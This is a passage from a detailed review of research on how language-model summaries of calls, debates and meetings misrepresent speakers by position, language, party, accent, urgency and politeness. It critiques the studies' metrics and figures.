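Scoring each speaker separately and averaging the results puts the paraphrase only slightly ahead of both faulty summaries. The paraphrase scores 0.21 lower than the faithful summary, and the summary that leaves out one speaker in three scores 0.26 lower. A model that rephrases more will therefore look less accurate, which makes different models' scores hard to compare. Comparing speakers within one model's summaries is safer.

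The example also shows that the method penalises leaving a speaker out more than giving them the opposite opinion, although most politicians would probably prefer to be left out. Two thirds of 0.77 is 0.51, which is the score we would expect if Ringo scored zero and the others were unaffected. With the opinions swapped, if Ringo keeps his 0.77, John and Paul must still average about 0.37.

The reconstruction step seems reliable. Three experts checked Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged them accurate in 96% of their verdicts. Four models also reconstructed the same 147 speeches, and the scores for any two models correlated at 0.74 or higher. These checks show that Qwen3 can find what a summary reports about a speaker, but not that BERTScore measures similarity equally well for every speech, which matters most for the results on language.

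### Speakers of less common languages

Cunningham and colleagues sorted the Parliament's languages into four levels by number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much of each language the models saw in training. They then estimated how a speaker's language affected the accuracy of the summary, controlling for speaking order. Speaking order had a larger effect than language for every model.

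Speakers of languages with fewer articles were represented less accurately. For speeches in the middle of a debate, the two Claude models were clearly less accurate for languages other than English. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 represented these speeches so poorly that no difference between languages was detectable.

The penalty remained even when the models worked from the official English translations. The researchers had expected it to disappear, because the models then had only English to understand. They suggest that the translations may have lost information. The Parliament's translators often worked through an intermediate language, so a speech might go from Estonian into French and then into English. Any loss along the way would show up when the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech.

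The similarity measure could produce the same result. The researchers compared an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, even when the model had worked from a translation. They used software that places words from many languages on a common scale of meaning. They acknowledge that such software has limitations for less common languages and that their sample contains few speeches in those languages. If the software matches Estonian to English less well than it matches English to English, Estonian speakers will get lower scores even when the summary is perfect. This would also explain why official translations didn't help.

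One could test this by scoring the official English translation of each speech against the original. If Estonian translations also scored lower than French ones, at least part of the penalty would come from the translation or the measure rather than the summariser. Until someone runs this test, the study is good evidence that speakers of less common languages get lower scores, but weaker evidence that language models treat them worse.

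### Parties and minority views

Both Claude models represented speakers from left-of-centre parties more accurately than other speakers, again after allowing for speaking order. Phi-4 did too, but only when it summarised each speech separately before combining the results. When it summarised the whole debate at once, it left out too many speakers for any difference between parties to be measured. Cunningham and colleagues do not describe this pattern for GPT-5. They cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern when much older models, including GPT-2 and BART, summarised political opinions from social media.

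The researchers then looked at recall and precision separately. Recall measures how much of a speech appears in the reconstruction, so it is low when the summary leaves things out. Precision measures how much of the reconstruction the speech supports, so it is low when the summary attributes things to speakers that they did not say. Left-of-centre parties had higher recall, which suggests that the summaries included more of what those parties said rather than misrepresenting their opponents.

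However, one scoring rule makes misrepresentation harder to detect. The software normally gives an empty reconstruction zero for both recall and precision. Cunningham and colleagues changed the precision to 1, since a summary that attributes nothing to a speaker attributes nothing false. This is reasonable for one speaker, but it raises a party's average precision whenever a summary leaves out one of the party's members. If the summaries left out right-of-centre speakers more often and also distorted what the others said, the omissions would partly hide the distortions. Averaging precision over only the speakers the summary mentions would avoid this.

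The higher recall may have causes other than politics. The published regression for parties adjusts for speaking order, but not for language or speech length. Length could matter a great deal, because two sentences in a summary cover more of a one-minute speech than of a five-minute one. If left-of-centre members gave shorter speeches, or more often spoke English, they would score higher even if the model did not favour their views. A better test would give the model the same speech twice and change only the speaker's party.

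A summary may also represent a speaker less well because few others share their view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test with 1,000 written opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. The people who wrote them indicated whether they thought their opinion was in the minority. Every model represented these self-described minority opinions less well than the rest.

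This is to be expected of any short summary, because one sentence can represent 300 people who make the same point, but an unusual opinion needs its own sentence. The proportional standard would even permit the difference, since an opinion held by one person in 1,000 would get almost no space. These were separate written comments, so the result may not apply to a meeting, where one person's objection can change the decision. A summary that leaves out that objection would make the decision look unanimous.

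### When the transcript doesn't show who spoke

The studies of calls and parliamentary debates used transcripts with speaker labels. In practice, software often has to work out from the recording who spoke when, a task called diarisation. The software groups stretches of speech by the sound of the voice, which is difficult when people interrupt one another or sit far from the microphone. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two transcription competitions, reports that one team dropped a method of separating voices because it confused speakers who took turns quickly in noisy recordings.

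Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, tested summaries made from transcripts of French political debates with no speaker labels. They work at Aday, a company in Paris whose own speech recognition produces such transcripts. To imitate these transcripts, the researchers took clean transcripts of public debates, deleted the speakers' names at the start of each turn, ran the turns together, removed punctuation and capital letters, and added recognition errors.

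In their example, the moderator asks Nicolas Sarkozy for his solutions, but François Hollande speaks next and promises to raise an allowance for schoolchildren by 25%. Without the speaker labels, Hollande's name is gone and his promise directly follows Sarkozy's name. A careful reader who knew nothing about the election would probably credit Sarkozy with the promise.

The researchers analysed their two best systems in detail. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, which they had trained further on debate summaries, identified all the speakers in 48.3% of debates and just one speaker in another 10%. Mistral 7B, which they had prompted to work in steps but not trained further, identified all the speakers in 17.2% and just one in another 17%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 29 debates, so the exact rates are uncertain. When the researchers tried the DeepSeek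 model on five of the company's own debates, it sometimes attributed quotations to politicians from its training examples.

The study doesn't show how much of this was due to the missing labels, because the researchers also added the other errors and didn't report how often the same systems named every speaker with the labels present. Both models are also far smaller than those most companies would use through an online service. Aday needs small models because it can't send confidential recordings to outside providers, and other organisations with sensitive recordings may have the same problem.

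Larger models can use clues in the conversation to correct wrong speaker labels. Banking calls contain many such clues. For example, only the adviser would ask for a date of birth. In NatWest's system, Gupta and colleagues instruct the model to correct the labels "customer" and "advisor" where necessary before it summarises. They don't separately report how often it gets the labels right. The approach should work better when speakers have clearly different roles than when their roles are similar, as in a meeting of five engineers.

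Giving the system a voice sample from each participant helps with meetings. *OSynth* (2026) reports results for an OpenAI system on 238 meetings with different amounts of background information. The system's score for naming the person responsible for each task was 0.20 higher with the most information, which included voice samples, than with the least. The paper attributes this mainly to the samples, because the system could look up each voice in a list of participants instead of inferring names from the conversation.

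Models also make mistakes when the labels are correct. Ramnath and colleagues found that 24% of their 192 summaries of conversations with an AI assistant put turns in the wrong order or attributed words to the wrong speaker. These conversations had only two speakers, "Human" and "Assistant", so they should have been easy to tell apart.

A related error is to state something a speaker said as a fact, which happened in 20.8% of the summaries. The sentence "The shop charged $480 fraudulently" omits that this is the customer's claim from the bank call. The bank has yet to investigate it. Ramnath and colleagues consider leaving out the speaker acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in a conversation between a bank and its client.

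### Accent, gender and seniority

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some people than with others. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, so the cause was how the systems processed the sound, not word choice. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research, also concludes that these systems disproportionately fail speakers of African American English.

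Speech recognition systems newer than the 2020 ones often use a language model to turn sound into text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares several systems and finds that this design does not amplify racial bias. The design also seems to reduce the insertion of words that nobody said in Indian-accented speech. A version of OpenAI's Whisper inserted such words at a rate of 9.62%, while every system with a language model stayed below 3.1%.

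Speech recognition errors can make a summary omit important facts without making it obviously wrong. In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 200-word summaries of informal phone calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian, using either human or automatic transcripts and translations. The share of a call's most important facts that the summary included fell by nearly half when the transcription and translation were automatic. The calls still supported more than 90% of the statements in the summaries, because GPT-4o wrote vaguer summaries when the input was garbled.

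The 90% figure is probably too favourable. Sung and colleagues used a small model to decide whether a call supported a statement. When they tested it on a public collection of conversations, it recognised only about 40% of the unsupported statements with the setting they chose and the whole conversation to search, though some of the collection's labels were wrong. It often made mistakes on statements that swapped the speakers, so it would be particularly bad at detecting misattribution.

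If errors make summaries vaguer, someone whose speech the software transcribes poorly may well lose more of their contribution than a colleague in the same meeting. This is an inference, because Sung and colleagues compared whole calls, and their errors came from translation as well as transcription. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) comes closer to testing it by comparing summaries based on human and automatic transcripts of African-accented conversations. But it uses an LLM judge to grade each summary's overall quality, which doesn't show whose remarks are missing.

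No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether a participant's gender, dialect, accent, seniority or speaking time affects how much of their contribution a meeting summary includes. The closest studies examine how summaries describe people. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) checks whether GPT-4o's meeting summaries misgender participants or assume their gender without evidence. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) reports race and gender patterns in summaries of life-story interviews.

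The missing tests would not be hard to run. To test for seniority, a researcher could take a transcript in which an intern and a director each make an important point, swap their job titles and see whether the summary still includes both points. Swapping male and female names would test for gender. Testing for accent would require new recordings of people with different accents reading the same lines. Amount of talk is harder to test, because people who talk more usually also say more that is worth including. A researcher could pad a participant's turns with repetition and check whether summaries then include that person's points more often.

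## Does it matter when something was said?

In the invented bank call, the customer refuses the $200 in turn 6 of 10 and thanks the agent in turn 10. The model's summary includes the thanks but not the refusal. Models may tend to drop refusals, or they may be less likely to include a remark from the middle of a transcript than one from the end, regardless of its content.

Position bias can take several forms. Lead bias, a preference for the beginning, is best known from summaries of news, because journalists put the most important facts first. Recency bias is a preference for the end. A summariser may also favour both ends and neglect the middle, so that a graph of how much survives from each part of the input is U-shaped. A measure that compares only the two ends will not detect this problem if the summary draws equally on both.

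### Earlier studies of long inputs

Models' tendency to neglect the middle of their input is usually named after *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They asked models a question, gave them a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models answered best when it was near the beginning or the end.

In 2024, Mathieu Ravaut and colleagues looked for the same pattern in summaries. They divided each source text into 20 equal parts and checked which parts contained the word pairs used in the summary, as *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) explains. Many models made little use of the middle. Also in 2024, David Wan and colleagues reported that models summarised the beginning and end of long documents faithfully but neglected the middle. Moving an important document to the middle of the input also made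 the summaries less faithful.

The models in these studies are now several generations old, but Liu's and Wan's teams used a strong method, moving the same material to different positions so that its importance could not explain the difference. Counting where a summary's words come from is weaker evidence, because people also draw unevenly on a conversation when they summarise it. Sun and colleagues cite two earlier collections, one of news interviews and one of Chinese meetings, in which the important information was mostly at the beginning and the end. If that is typical, a model that takes somewhat less from the middle may be summarising as a careful person would, even though the proportional standard would count it as biased.

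### Speaking order in the European Parliament

The parliamentary study by Cunningham and colleagues, which scored how well a summary lets a reader reconstruct each speech, offers the most detailed evidence on conversations. The researchers fitted a curve to these fidelity scores for each model:

log(μ ÷ (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here μ is the expected fidelity and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from about 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last. The logarithm keeps the predictions between 0 and 1. β₀ sets the level for the first speaker, β₁ makes the curve rise or fall, and β₂ lets it bend, so fidelity can recover towards the end.

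For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311 when the model summarises a whole debate at once. Halfway through the debate, x is 0.5 and the right-hand side comes to −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828, or −1.551. The expected fidelity is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.551), or 0.17. The same calculation for all five models gives these predictions:

| Model | First speaker | Halfway through | Last speaker |
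|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Comparisons along a row, within one model, are more reliable than comparisons down a column, between models, because the fidelity score penalises models that rephrase more. Claude Sonnet 4's score for the opening speaker was more than two and a half times its score for a speaker halfway through. Its score was lowest about two thirds of the way through, around the seventeenth speech in a debate of 25, and rose only slightly after that. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern. Both Claude models mainly favoured the beginning, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the end.

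These averages can hide complete omissions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many of the middle speakers entirely, so those speakers scored about zero. Claude Sonnet 4 may also have left some out. If every middle speaker it mentioned had scored 0.46, an average of 0.17 would mean that it omitted about six in ten middle speakers.

The study describes GPT-5 inconsistently. One passage says it had no speaking-order bias, while others say that all five models were biased and underrepresented the middle of the conversation. The coefficients suggest that GPT-5 represented later speakers slightly less well, but its curve has no significant upward bend, so it represented the middle no worse than the end.

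Speaking order may also reflect importance. European Parliament debates often open with the member responsible for a report or with a commissioner, and the party groups' lead speakers usually come before ordinary members. A careful human might well give these people more space, and the regression doesn't control for their roles. But GPT-5 summarised the same debates much more evenly, so importance can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 may have written longer summaries with room for more speakers; the study doesn't report their length.

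The gap between the first and middle speakers in Claude Sonnet 4's summaries also narrowed when the model summarised each speech separately and combined the results in stages. This suggests that some of the gap came from processing the whole debate at once.

The shape of the curve is less certain than its direction, because an equation with a single bend can't show a sudden drop. If a model covered the first two speakers in detail and treated everyone else alike, the fitted curve would still fall gradually and might turn up at the end.

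### How PoSum-Bench scores position

Sun and colleagues, most of whom work at the telecoms company Orange, built PoSum-Bench to measure position bias without using human-written summaries. It contains 2,773 conversations, 2,273 in English and 500 in French. The English conversations range from Twitter exchanges of about 100 words to city council meetings of more than 10,000, and include 500 sales calls that ChatGPT generated and people checked. The French conversations are all calls to the Paris public transport operator. The researchers had ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, summarise the conversations. They tested GPT-4o separately.

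The method works from what a summary skips:

1. Software converts each turn of the conversation and each sentence of the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It scores how well each turn matches its closest summary sentence, relative to the other sentences.
3. It counts a turn as skipped if this score, after rescaling, is more than one standard deviation below the average for the conversation.
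4. It calculates a leading score, which is higher when the skipped turns come late, and a recency score, which is higher when they come early.
5. The higher of the two scores gives the direction of the bias. The size is the difference between them multiplied by ln(e + T), where T is the number of tokens in the conversation.

The cut-off in step 3 is relative, so the method usually marks roughly a fifth or a sixth of the turns as skipped, no matter how complete the summary is. The method can show which turns a summary covers worst, but not whether the summary left them out.

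In short English conversations, averaging 667 tokens, the ten models' average bias ranged from 1.34 to 1.62. It was below 0.1 in medium-length conversations and 0.03 in long ones, which averaged about 20,500 tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest that richer content may reduce positional preferences. They also warn that models may just summarise long conversations poorly, and that low coverage could then hide a preference. This is plausible, since GPT-4o rated a sample of the summaries on three qualities and gave coverage the lowest average score, 3.4 out of 5.

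### Does bias really disappear in long conversations?

The formula itself could produce much of this fall. To check their method, Sun and colleagues made control summaries by copying part of each conversation. Some contained only the first 35%, so they were equally one-sided at every conversation length. Yet their average bias score fell from 1.55 in short conversations to 0.24 in medium ones and 0.09 in long ones.

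The most likely cause is an extra division. The leading and recency scores are already weighted averages over the skipped turns, with weights that add up to 1, but the formula also divides each score by the number of skipped turns. This lowers the score of longer conversations, which have more skipped turns. The length factor in step 5 works in the opposite direction, but it rises only from about 6.5 for the average short conversation to 9.9 for the average long one.

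If a summary of a 300-turn, 10,000-token meeting skips the whole last fifth, or 60 turns, and the longest skipped turn is halfway through that stretch, the bias is about 0.07. This is close to the models' average for medium-length conversations. Without the extra division, it would be about 4.1. A summary of a six-message Twitter exchange that skips only the last message has a bias of about 3.

Another problem is that, in practice, the longest skipped turn almost entirely determines the result. Each skipped turn has a weight proportional to e raised to the power of its word count, so a turn ten words longer than another counts about 22,000 times as much. In the 300-turn meeting above, the bias would be about 0.77 if the longest skipped turn were the first of the 60 and about 0.04 if it were the last, although the summary leaves out the same stretch in both cases.

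The high scores for short conversations are also hard to interpret. Control summaries copied at random from the middle averaged 1.86 to 1.96, higher than any model's, although they favoured neither end. When a summary skips only one or two turns, those turns usually lie closer to one end than the other, which produces a large score by chance. As with the fidelity gap, the average ignores direction, so these chance scores don't cancel out.

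The direction of the preference is more informative. At every length, the method correctly classified about 80% of the controls copied from the first 35% of a conversation as favouring the beginning. When the ten models summarised short English conversations, 37 to 47% of their summaries favoured the beginning, 23 to 32% favoured the end, and the rest showed no preference. GPT-4o's summaries favoured the beginning more often, in 61% of cases, and the end in 29%. In long conversations, every model's summaries favoured the beginning and the end almost equally often.

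However, the result for short conversations depends on the cut-off for counting a turn as skipped. At the default cut-off of one standard deviation, all ten open models lean towards the beginning. At 0.9 standard deviations, nine of the ten lean towards the end. The researchers publish both sets of figures but give no strong reason to prefer one, so we can't tell from the benchmark which end these models favour.

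One of the published examples shows how the method can go wrong. A shopper complains on Twitter that people without children are using a supermarket's parent-and-child parking spaces, and a six-message exchange follows. The control summary is a copy of the first message, but the method marks only the second message as skipped. It therefore gives the summary a leading score of 0.56 and a recency score of 0.92, and wrongly classifies it as favouring the end of the conversation.

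Most models' summaries of the French calls slightly favoured the end. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because customer service calls usually reach a resolution there. But 49 to 55% of the French controls copied from the middle were also classified as favouring the end, compared with 46 to 55% of the models' summaries. This lean may therefore come from the method. Even if it is real, it could reflect the type of conversation rather than the language, because all the French conversations come from one call centre.

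PoSum-Bench also can't detect when a summary neglects the middle of a conversation. If the skipped turns cluster around the midpoint, the leading and recency scores nearly cancel out and the summary counts as almost unbiased. The near-even results for long meetings are some evidence that models did not consistently favour one end over the other, but the summaries could still have left out most of the middle.

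### Customer calls and short chats

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found an average position gap of 0.161 for customer calls, which is about what chance alone could produce. The gap differed little between the 20 models, from 0.151 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.179 for Llama 3.2 1B. Its direction matters more than its size, because all the models consistently over-represented early parts of the calls, which would be unlikely if the differences were random.

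To correct the biases they had found, the researchers later wrote an instruction to include more details from the last three fifths of the call. This suggests that the summaries had included too little from the end as well as from the middle, which is a preference for the beginning rather than the U-shaped pattern of the earlier studies. The measurement may understate this preference, because if a customer explains her problem at the start and repeats it near the end, one sentence about the problem counts for both parts of the call.

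In most calls, though, the customer explains the problem first. Since the summaries also over-represented statements of the problem, models may select early turns for their content rather than their position. Either way, the effect on someone who relies on the summary is much the same. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues note that resolution steps, decisions to escalate and final confirmations usually come in the middle of a call or later. In the bank call, a summary focused on the first two fifths would describe the fraud and the identity check but not the dispute or the cancelled card.

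Ramnath and colleagues found a different pattern in summaries of chats with an AI assistant. Llama 3.3 70B most often left out turns from the middle of the conversation. The researchers think this is because the chats tend to open with greetings, which did not count as omissions, and because the summaries focus on the ending.

Their definition of the middle also favours this result. They counted the first two turns of a chat as the start and the last two as the end, which leaves six turns in the middle of a ten-turn chat and 16 in the middle of a 20-turn chat. If the model dropped turns at random, 60% of the omissions in the shorter chat and 80% in the longer one would fall in the middle. Excluding greetings raises these shares further. The finding rests on only 57 summaries. It shows where a checker should look for missing turns, but not that a turn in the middle is more likely to be left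 out than one at the start or end.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Conversations | What it measured | Pattern found | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Parliamentary debates | Fidelity to each speaker | Four of five models neglected the middle | Early speakers may be more important |
| Sun and colleagues | Twitter exchanges to council meetings | Position of poorly matched turns | Unclear in short conversations, balanced ends in long ones | Can't detect a neglected middle |
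| Mayilvaghanan and colleagues | Customer calls | Share of claims from each fifth | Too much from early parts | Callers state their problem early |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Short chats with an AI assistant | Turns missing from the summary | Most missing turns in the middle | Most turns count as middle |

The findings seem to conflict largely because the studies measured parts of different sizes. In the call study, nearly every summary included something from every fifth of the call, while the debate summaries left out many of the middle speakers. By the call study's measure, a summary of a 25-speech debate would cover the middle fifth even if it mentioned only one of the five speeches there.

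The type of conversation also matters. In a debate, most speeches come from different people, so leaving out a speech often removes its speaker from the summary. The two people on a call keep returning to the same problem, so a point left out from turn 100 may still be included from turn 200. Neglecting the middle of a call would therefore do less visible damage, unless something important happened only there, like the customer's refusal in the bank call.

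Liu's and Wan's teams moved the same document to different places, but none of the four studies did this with a remark. A researcher could do it fairly easily in a debate by shuffling the speeches that don't reply to one another. Most turns in a call depend on the ones before them, but a few could be moved. For example, a customer could give her new phone number in turn 20 or in turn 150, and the researcher could check whether it reaches the summary in both cases.

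The choice of model also makes a large difference, at least in debates. GPT-5's predicted fidelity fell by 0.08 between the first speaker and the midpoint, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models don't necessarily summarise more evenly. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model in the four studies, came out about two months after GPT-5 but had a much steeper drop. Both models have since been superseded, and these results can't show whether their successors still neglect the middle of a debate.

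## Do summaries show how urgent or how polite a speaker was?

Position can't explain every omission in the invented bank call. The customer asks for her card to be cancelled "right now" in turn 2. The first sentence of the summary comes from that same turn, but it mentions the fraud and leaves out the urgency of her request.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues use almost the same case, a customer who needs to stop a fraudulent transaction "right now!", to explain why a summary should preserve urgency. BlindSpot has five labels for urgency and five for politeness:

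| Urgency | Typical wording | Politeness | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No urgent language | None | No "please" or "thank you" |
| Low | "when you can", "at your convenience" | Minimal | A single "please" or "thank you" |
| Moderate | "soon", "shortly" | Standard | "please let me know", "thanks for waiting" |
| High | "ASAP", "urgent" | Elevated | Several courtesies, with "sir", "madam" or "kindly" |
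| Critical | "immediately", "right now", "without delay" | Impolite | Rude language |

The labels depend more on wording than on the situation. An agent who says "I'll be with you shortly" has used moderately urgent language, even if nobody is in a hurry. A customer who says "I have no money for food until you unlock my account" has an urgent problem but has used none of the listed phrases.

### Using an urgent turn without reporting the urgency

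A summary can include what someone said in an urgent turn without showing that it was urgent. BlindSpot's score for the bank call depends on whether it measures if the summary includes what was said or if it shows the urgency.

Suppose GPT-4o, the model that assigns the labels, marks turn 2 as critical and the other nine turns as having no urgency, so the transcript has two types of label. If each claim in the summary takes the labels of the turns it came from, the fraud claim is critical and urgency coverage is 100%. If GPT-4o labels the claims by their wording instead, all seven have no urgency and coverage is 50%. The summary is the same in both cases, and its reader doesn't learn that the customer was in a hurry.

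Labels taken from the source turns show whether the model skipped the urgent parts of the call, while labels for the summary's wording better reflect what a colleague would learn from reading it.

### Two tables that disagree

The conflict between the paper's main table and its appendix is largest for urgency, and it also affects politeness and sentiment:

| Dimension | Coverage, main table | Coverage, appendix | Fidelity gap, main table | Fidelity gap, appendix |
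|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 92.5% | 19.1% | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Politeness | 94.6% | 61.7% | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment | 82.6% | 61.9% | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The most likely explanation, inferred from the published prompts, is that the main table uses labels from the source turns and the appendix uses labels for the summary's wording.

The prompt for labelling a summary's wording covers eight dimensions, including urgency, politeness and sentiment. For all eight, average coverage is lower in the appendix than in the main table. For the four dimensions the prompt does not cover (position, turn length, repetition and entity types), average coverage is the same in both tables. The lower coverage in the appendix makes sense because a claim that matches several turns can pick up several urgency labels from them, but GPT-4o gives the claim's own wording only one.

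Disfluency doesn't fit this explanation. Its coverage falls from 68.6% in the main table to 53.2% in the appendix, although the summary prompt has no instruction about hesitations and false starts. Written summaries rarely contain either.

The appendix table also has errors that relabelling can't explain. It gives the overall average coverage as 80.68%, but its coverage entries average about 57%. Its overall average gap doesn't match its entries either. Its gaps for the order of events and for shifts in emotion are Jensen–Shannon divergences, the measure used in the paper's first version. The table may therefore combine results from different stages of the work. *Mitigating Bias in AI Call Summaries* (Kawin M., Gupta and Kumar, 2025), a post by the same researchers on their company's website, gives a third set of figures. For example, it puts speaker coverage at 96.8%, compared with 98.1%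 in the paper's main table and 96.4% in the appendix.

### How much urgency do summaries lose?

If the inference is correct, the models used material from turns at nearly every level of urgency but seldom wrote anything that sounded urgent. A reader would usually learn what the customer wanted but not how soon they wanted it.

Even then, 19.1% would be an unreliable estimate of how much urgency survives. Nearly every long call has some turns without urgent language, and nearly every summary has some claims without it. If "none" counted as a match, coverage would be at least 20% even for a call with all five urgency levels, but the average is lower than that, and for Llama 3.2 1B it is only 6.4%.

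The researchers may have left "none" out of the count. The figure would then mean that summaries express about a fifth of the levels of urgent language in a call. But that alone couldn't explain the difference between the tables. If a typical call had "none" and one other level, and summaries always covered "none", coverage of 92.5% would mean that they covered the other level 85% of the time.

Another possibility is that GPT-4o labelled ordinary turns and ordinary claims differently. The prompt for transcripts includes a sample answer that gives a greeting "low" urgency. If GPT-4o followed that example for transcripts but labelled plain summary sentences "none", most turns would have one label and most claims another, even when nobody on the call was in a hurry. Much of the apparent loss would then be a labelling error. The gap of 0.81 is about what such an error would produce.

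If the inference is wrong and the main table measures the summary's own wording, urgency is one of the qualities models preserve best. The sample summaries in the paper make this hard to believe. In one call, a customer can't get into the account that holds her wages. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that she "needs money urgently". A summary by OpenAI's o4-mini, apparently of the same call, covers the mix-up between two accounts, the documents she must send and the wait of up to 12 hours, but leaves out that she needed the money soon. Her problem, unlike the bank customer's, was still unsolved when the call ended, so the next agent would have had good reason to want this information.

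Two examples can't show how often this happens. The published results suggest that models rarely skip urgent turns altogether, but they don't provide a reliable figure for how often summaries show that something was urgent. The researchers later wrote an instruction to correct the models' biases. It doesn't mention urgency or politeness, which would be understandable if they relied on the high figures in the main table.

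A researcher could avoid the labelling problem by taking a call in which the customer wants something done "right now", changing those words to "when you can", and having a model summarise both versions several times. If readers couldn't tell which summaries came from the urgent version, the model would have left out the urgency.

### Urgent facts and urgent words

In medicine, urgency usually depends on the patient's condition, not on words such as "ASAP". *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) describes a six-level scale for patient messages, from life-threatening symptoms that need emergency care to symptoms that need no attention. One example at the most urgent level is a patient who casually mentions "really bad shortness of breath today". BlindSpot would probably detect little or no urgent language in this message. A summary that reported "severe shortness of breath" could preserve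 the urgency without using any urgent language.

A single phrase can determine how urgent a message is. For *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), annotators labelled each message by its most severe sign and, when unsure, chose the more urgent of two neighbouring categories. A summary that kept four mild symptoms but dropped a dangerous one could therefore put the patient in the wrong category.

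BlindSpot's scores are not designed to show whether a summary preserves urgency. If a call of average length has only one critical turn and the summary omits it, the fidelity gap rises by about 0.003. Coverage is more sensitive, but it falls as much when a summary omits "at your convenience" as when it omits "right now". Comparing the highest urgency level in the call with the highest in the summary would make more sense. In the bank call, that level falls from critical to none.

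No published study seems to test directly whether summaries of patients' messages preserve their urgency. Related research has models assess or advise patients instead. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) studies conversations between emergency department nurses and patients. It reports that models rely too heavily on the chief complaint, the main problem that brought the patient in, and take too little account of what comes out later. The researchers looked for warning signs in the rest of the conversation, such as severe pain or a fall from more than twenty feet. If models have the same tendency when they summarise, they would be especially likely to leave out a warning sign that a patient mentions late. But a model that misjudges a sign may still include it in a summary, where a nurse could notice it.

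Models can also make a serious case sound less urgent than it is. *Assessing retina-specific ophthalmic counseling generated by an early public large language model* compared the urgency of invented eye cases with the urgency of a model's advice about them. For the most urgent cases, which scored 5, the advice had a median score of 4. For cases that scored 3, the advice also had a median of 3 but tended to score slightly higher than the cases. The advice was therefore closer to the middle of the scale than the cases were. The study tested an early chatbot giving advice, so it is weak evidence about how current models summarise.

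### When people mention rudeness

Most courtesies don't belong in a summary. A record of a call would be worse if it included every "please" and "thanks for waiting", so a good summary should score badly on any measure that rewards preserving all levels of politeness. Experiments suggest that people who write summaries mention manners mainly when someone is rude.

Roman, Piwek and Carvalho (2004), in *Politeness and Summarization*, asked 30 people at a Brazilian university to summarise four computer-generated conversations between a car salesman and a customer. Ten wrote as if they were the customer, ten as if they were the salesman and ten as if they had overheard the conversation. The table shows how many in each group mentioned the speakers' behaviour.

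| Conversation | As the customer | As the salesman | As an observer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both polite, longer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 30 |
| Customer rude | 6 | 10 | 9 | 25 of 30 |
| Salesman rude | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 of 30 |
| Both polite, shorter | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 30 |

People mentioned the speakers' behaviour in 53 of the 60 summaries of rude conversations and in 7 of the 60 summaries of polite ones. Eight summaries of the conversation with the rude salesman described only the speakers' behaviour and left out the car's features.

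Summarisers assigned blame differently depending on which speaker they wrote as. When the customer was rude, all ten people who wrote as the salesman described her as rude, impatient or something similar. Of the ten who wrote as the customer, six mentioned behaviour, and all six blamed the salesman. When the salesman was rude, some of those who wrote as him complained that the customer was unpleasant or asked too many questions.

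These results are another reason not to judge a model's summary against an agent's own notes. The notes may well mention that a call went badly, but the agent has a reason to blame the customer. The observers in the experiment better represent a careful human summariser.

The rates may not apply to business records. Roman and colleagues told people to write as if they were telling a friend what had happened, which invites comments on behaviour. The customer bought the car in both polite conversations but in neither rude one, so people may have mentioned the rudeness partly because it explained the outcome. The conversations also came in a fixed order, and the researchers suspect that the two rude ones made people more attentive to manners in the short polite one that followed.

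A lack of space doesn't seem to make people leave out rudeness. In *Sentiment and Behaviour Annotation in a Corpus of Dialogue Summaries* (Roman, Piwek and colleagues, 2015), the same 30 people also wrote summaries of no more than a tenth of the original length. These averaged only 16 and 12 words for the two rude conversations, but people still mentioned politeness about as often as when they had no length limit.

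Roman, Piwek and colleagues later collected a much larger set of human summaries. *Introducing a Corpus of Human-Authored Dialogue Summaries in Portuguese* (2013) describes 1,808 summaries by 452 people of four film scenes between customers and sellers. The team chose scenes that an earlier group of readers had rated as clearly polite or impolite, and excluded summarisers who recognised any of the films. The summaries are public, so researchers could have current models summarise the same scenes and check whether the models mention rudeness as often as people do.

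### Do models make rude speakers sound polite?

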